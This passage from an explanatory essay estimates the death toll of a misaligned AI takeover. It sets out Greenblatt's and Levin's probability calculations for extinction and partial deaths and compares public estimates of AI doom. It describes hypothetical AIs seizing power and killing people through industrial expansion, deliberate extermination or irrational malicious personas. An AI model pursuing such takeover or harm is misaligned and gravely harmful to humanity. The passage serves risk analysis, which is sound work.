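Greenblatt turned these considerations into numbers, which he describes as speculative. He thought there was about an 85 percent chance that AIs in power would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive. He put the chance that a slight motive would not be enough at about 20 percent, for instance because the AIs were impatient or caught up in a race with one another. The chance that people have this protection and that it works is therefore

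0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68,

or roughly 70 percent. He then estimated the deaths from each cause, assuming that misaligned AIs do take over:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average, including in extinction |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| AIs that actively want to kill people | 4% | 8% chance that many people die, including in extinction |

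The takeover figures assume that industry hasn't already killed everyone. Overall, he put the chance of extinction within 300 years of a takeover at about 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expected about 35 percent of people to die on average. That makes the expected share of people killed about half (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51).

His result depends heavily on the 85 percent chance that an AI would care even slightly. The same reader who imagined the simulated humans put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent, and most of that came from possible dealings with aliens. Using 12.5 percent instead lowers the chance that slight concern saves people from roughly 70 percent to 10 percent. Greenblatt thinks that without any motive to spare people, AIs with effectively all power would kill everyone.

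Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects an AI to kill either very few people or nearly everyone, rather than a number in the middle of this range. He thinks people would fight rather than let industry make the planet unlivable, and that they would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also argues that defences tend to hold until they suddenly fail. Hospitals keep deaths low in an epidemic until there are too many patients, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses.

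He compares the range of possible outcomes to airliner accidents. Most accidents kill nobody. Roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around half the passengers, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would do that. He thinks an AI would similarly need an unusual combination of power and intentions to kill about half of humanity.

Levin gives a 29 percent chance of extinction, or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo. He gives an 8 percent chance that superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. From this he calculates that a takeover would kill about 89 percent of people on average. That figure follows if every takeover is in the first two groups and half of humanity dies on average in the second:

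(29 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ (29 + 8) = 0.89.

Several versions of the scenario without self-improvement could end in a takeover that kills almost nobody, since people hand over much of the power themselves. Such outcomes would lower the average death toll across takeover scenarios.

His argument for two extremes is also weaker when the AI is only modestly superhuman, because it relies partly on the AI's power growing so fast that it could kill humanity many times over. Wars between more evenly matched opponents often end between those extremes. The Second World War, for example, killed about 3 percent of the people alive at the time. A long war against AIs that could barely win might kill billions and still leave survivors, particularly if the AIs needed workers.

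Levin also expects some rogue AIs to be irrational, because current models often seem to defy people when slipping into a hallucinating or malicious persona. Such an AI might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests, so calculations about how little it would lose by sparing people would not apply.

### How likely people think extinction is

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade. According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, he was speaking after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Maxwell (2026) adds in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger considered current risks low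 and was talking about a future without proper safeguards.

Other estimates cover almost the whole possible range. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99 percent and Elon Musk at around 20 percent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 percent, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at 10 to 20 percent. Yann LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Vermeer writes that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent. Hinton said that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

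The estimates use different definitions of "doom". Some count only the death of every human, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at 25 percent. If that is right and the chance of a takeover is 20 percent, the chance of extinction from takeover is 5 percent. Two people who accepted these figures could still put the chance of doom at 20 percent and 5 percent, because one counted disempowerment and the other counted only extinction.

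If all of the extinction risk came from takeover, Hubinger's 10 percent chance of extinction would require a 40 percent chance of takeover on Greenblatt's numbers. It would require only about 13 percent on Levin's, where extinction or something close to it accounts for 29 of the 37 percentage points of takeover risk.

None of these estimates covers only takeover without self-improvement. One of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, thinks it could be more likely than not that humans are completely disempowered and go extinct. He includes both a fast takeover like the one in *AI 2027* and a gradual loss of influence, but doesn't say how much each contributes. Greenblatt's and Levin's figures for deaths after a takeover are more relevant because they don't depend on how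 likely a takeover is. But both men mostly have in mind AIs powerful enough to rebuild the planet or exterminate humanity at will, and neither gives a separate figure for AIs that barely won.
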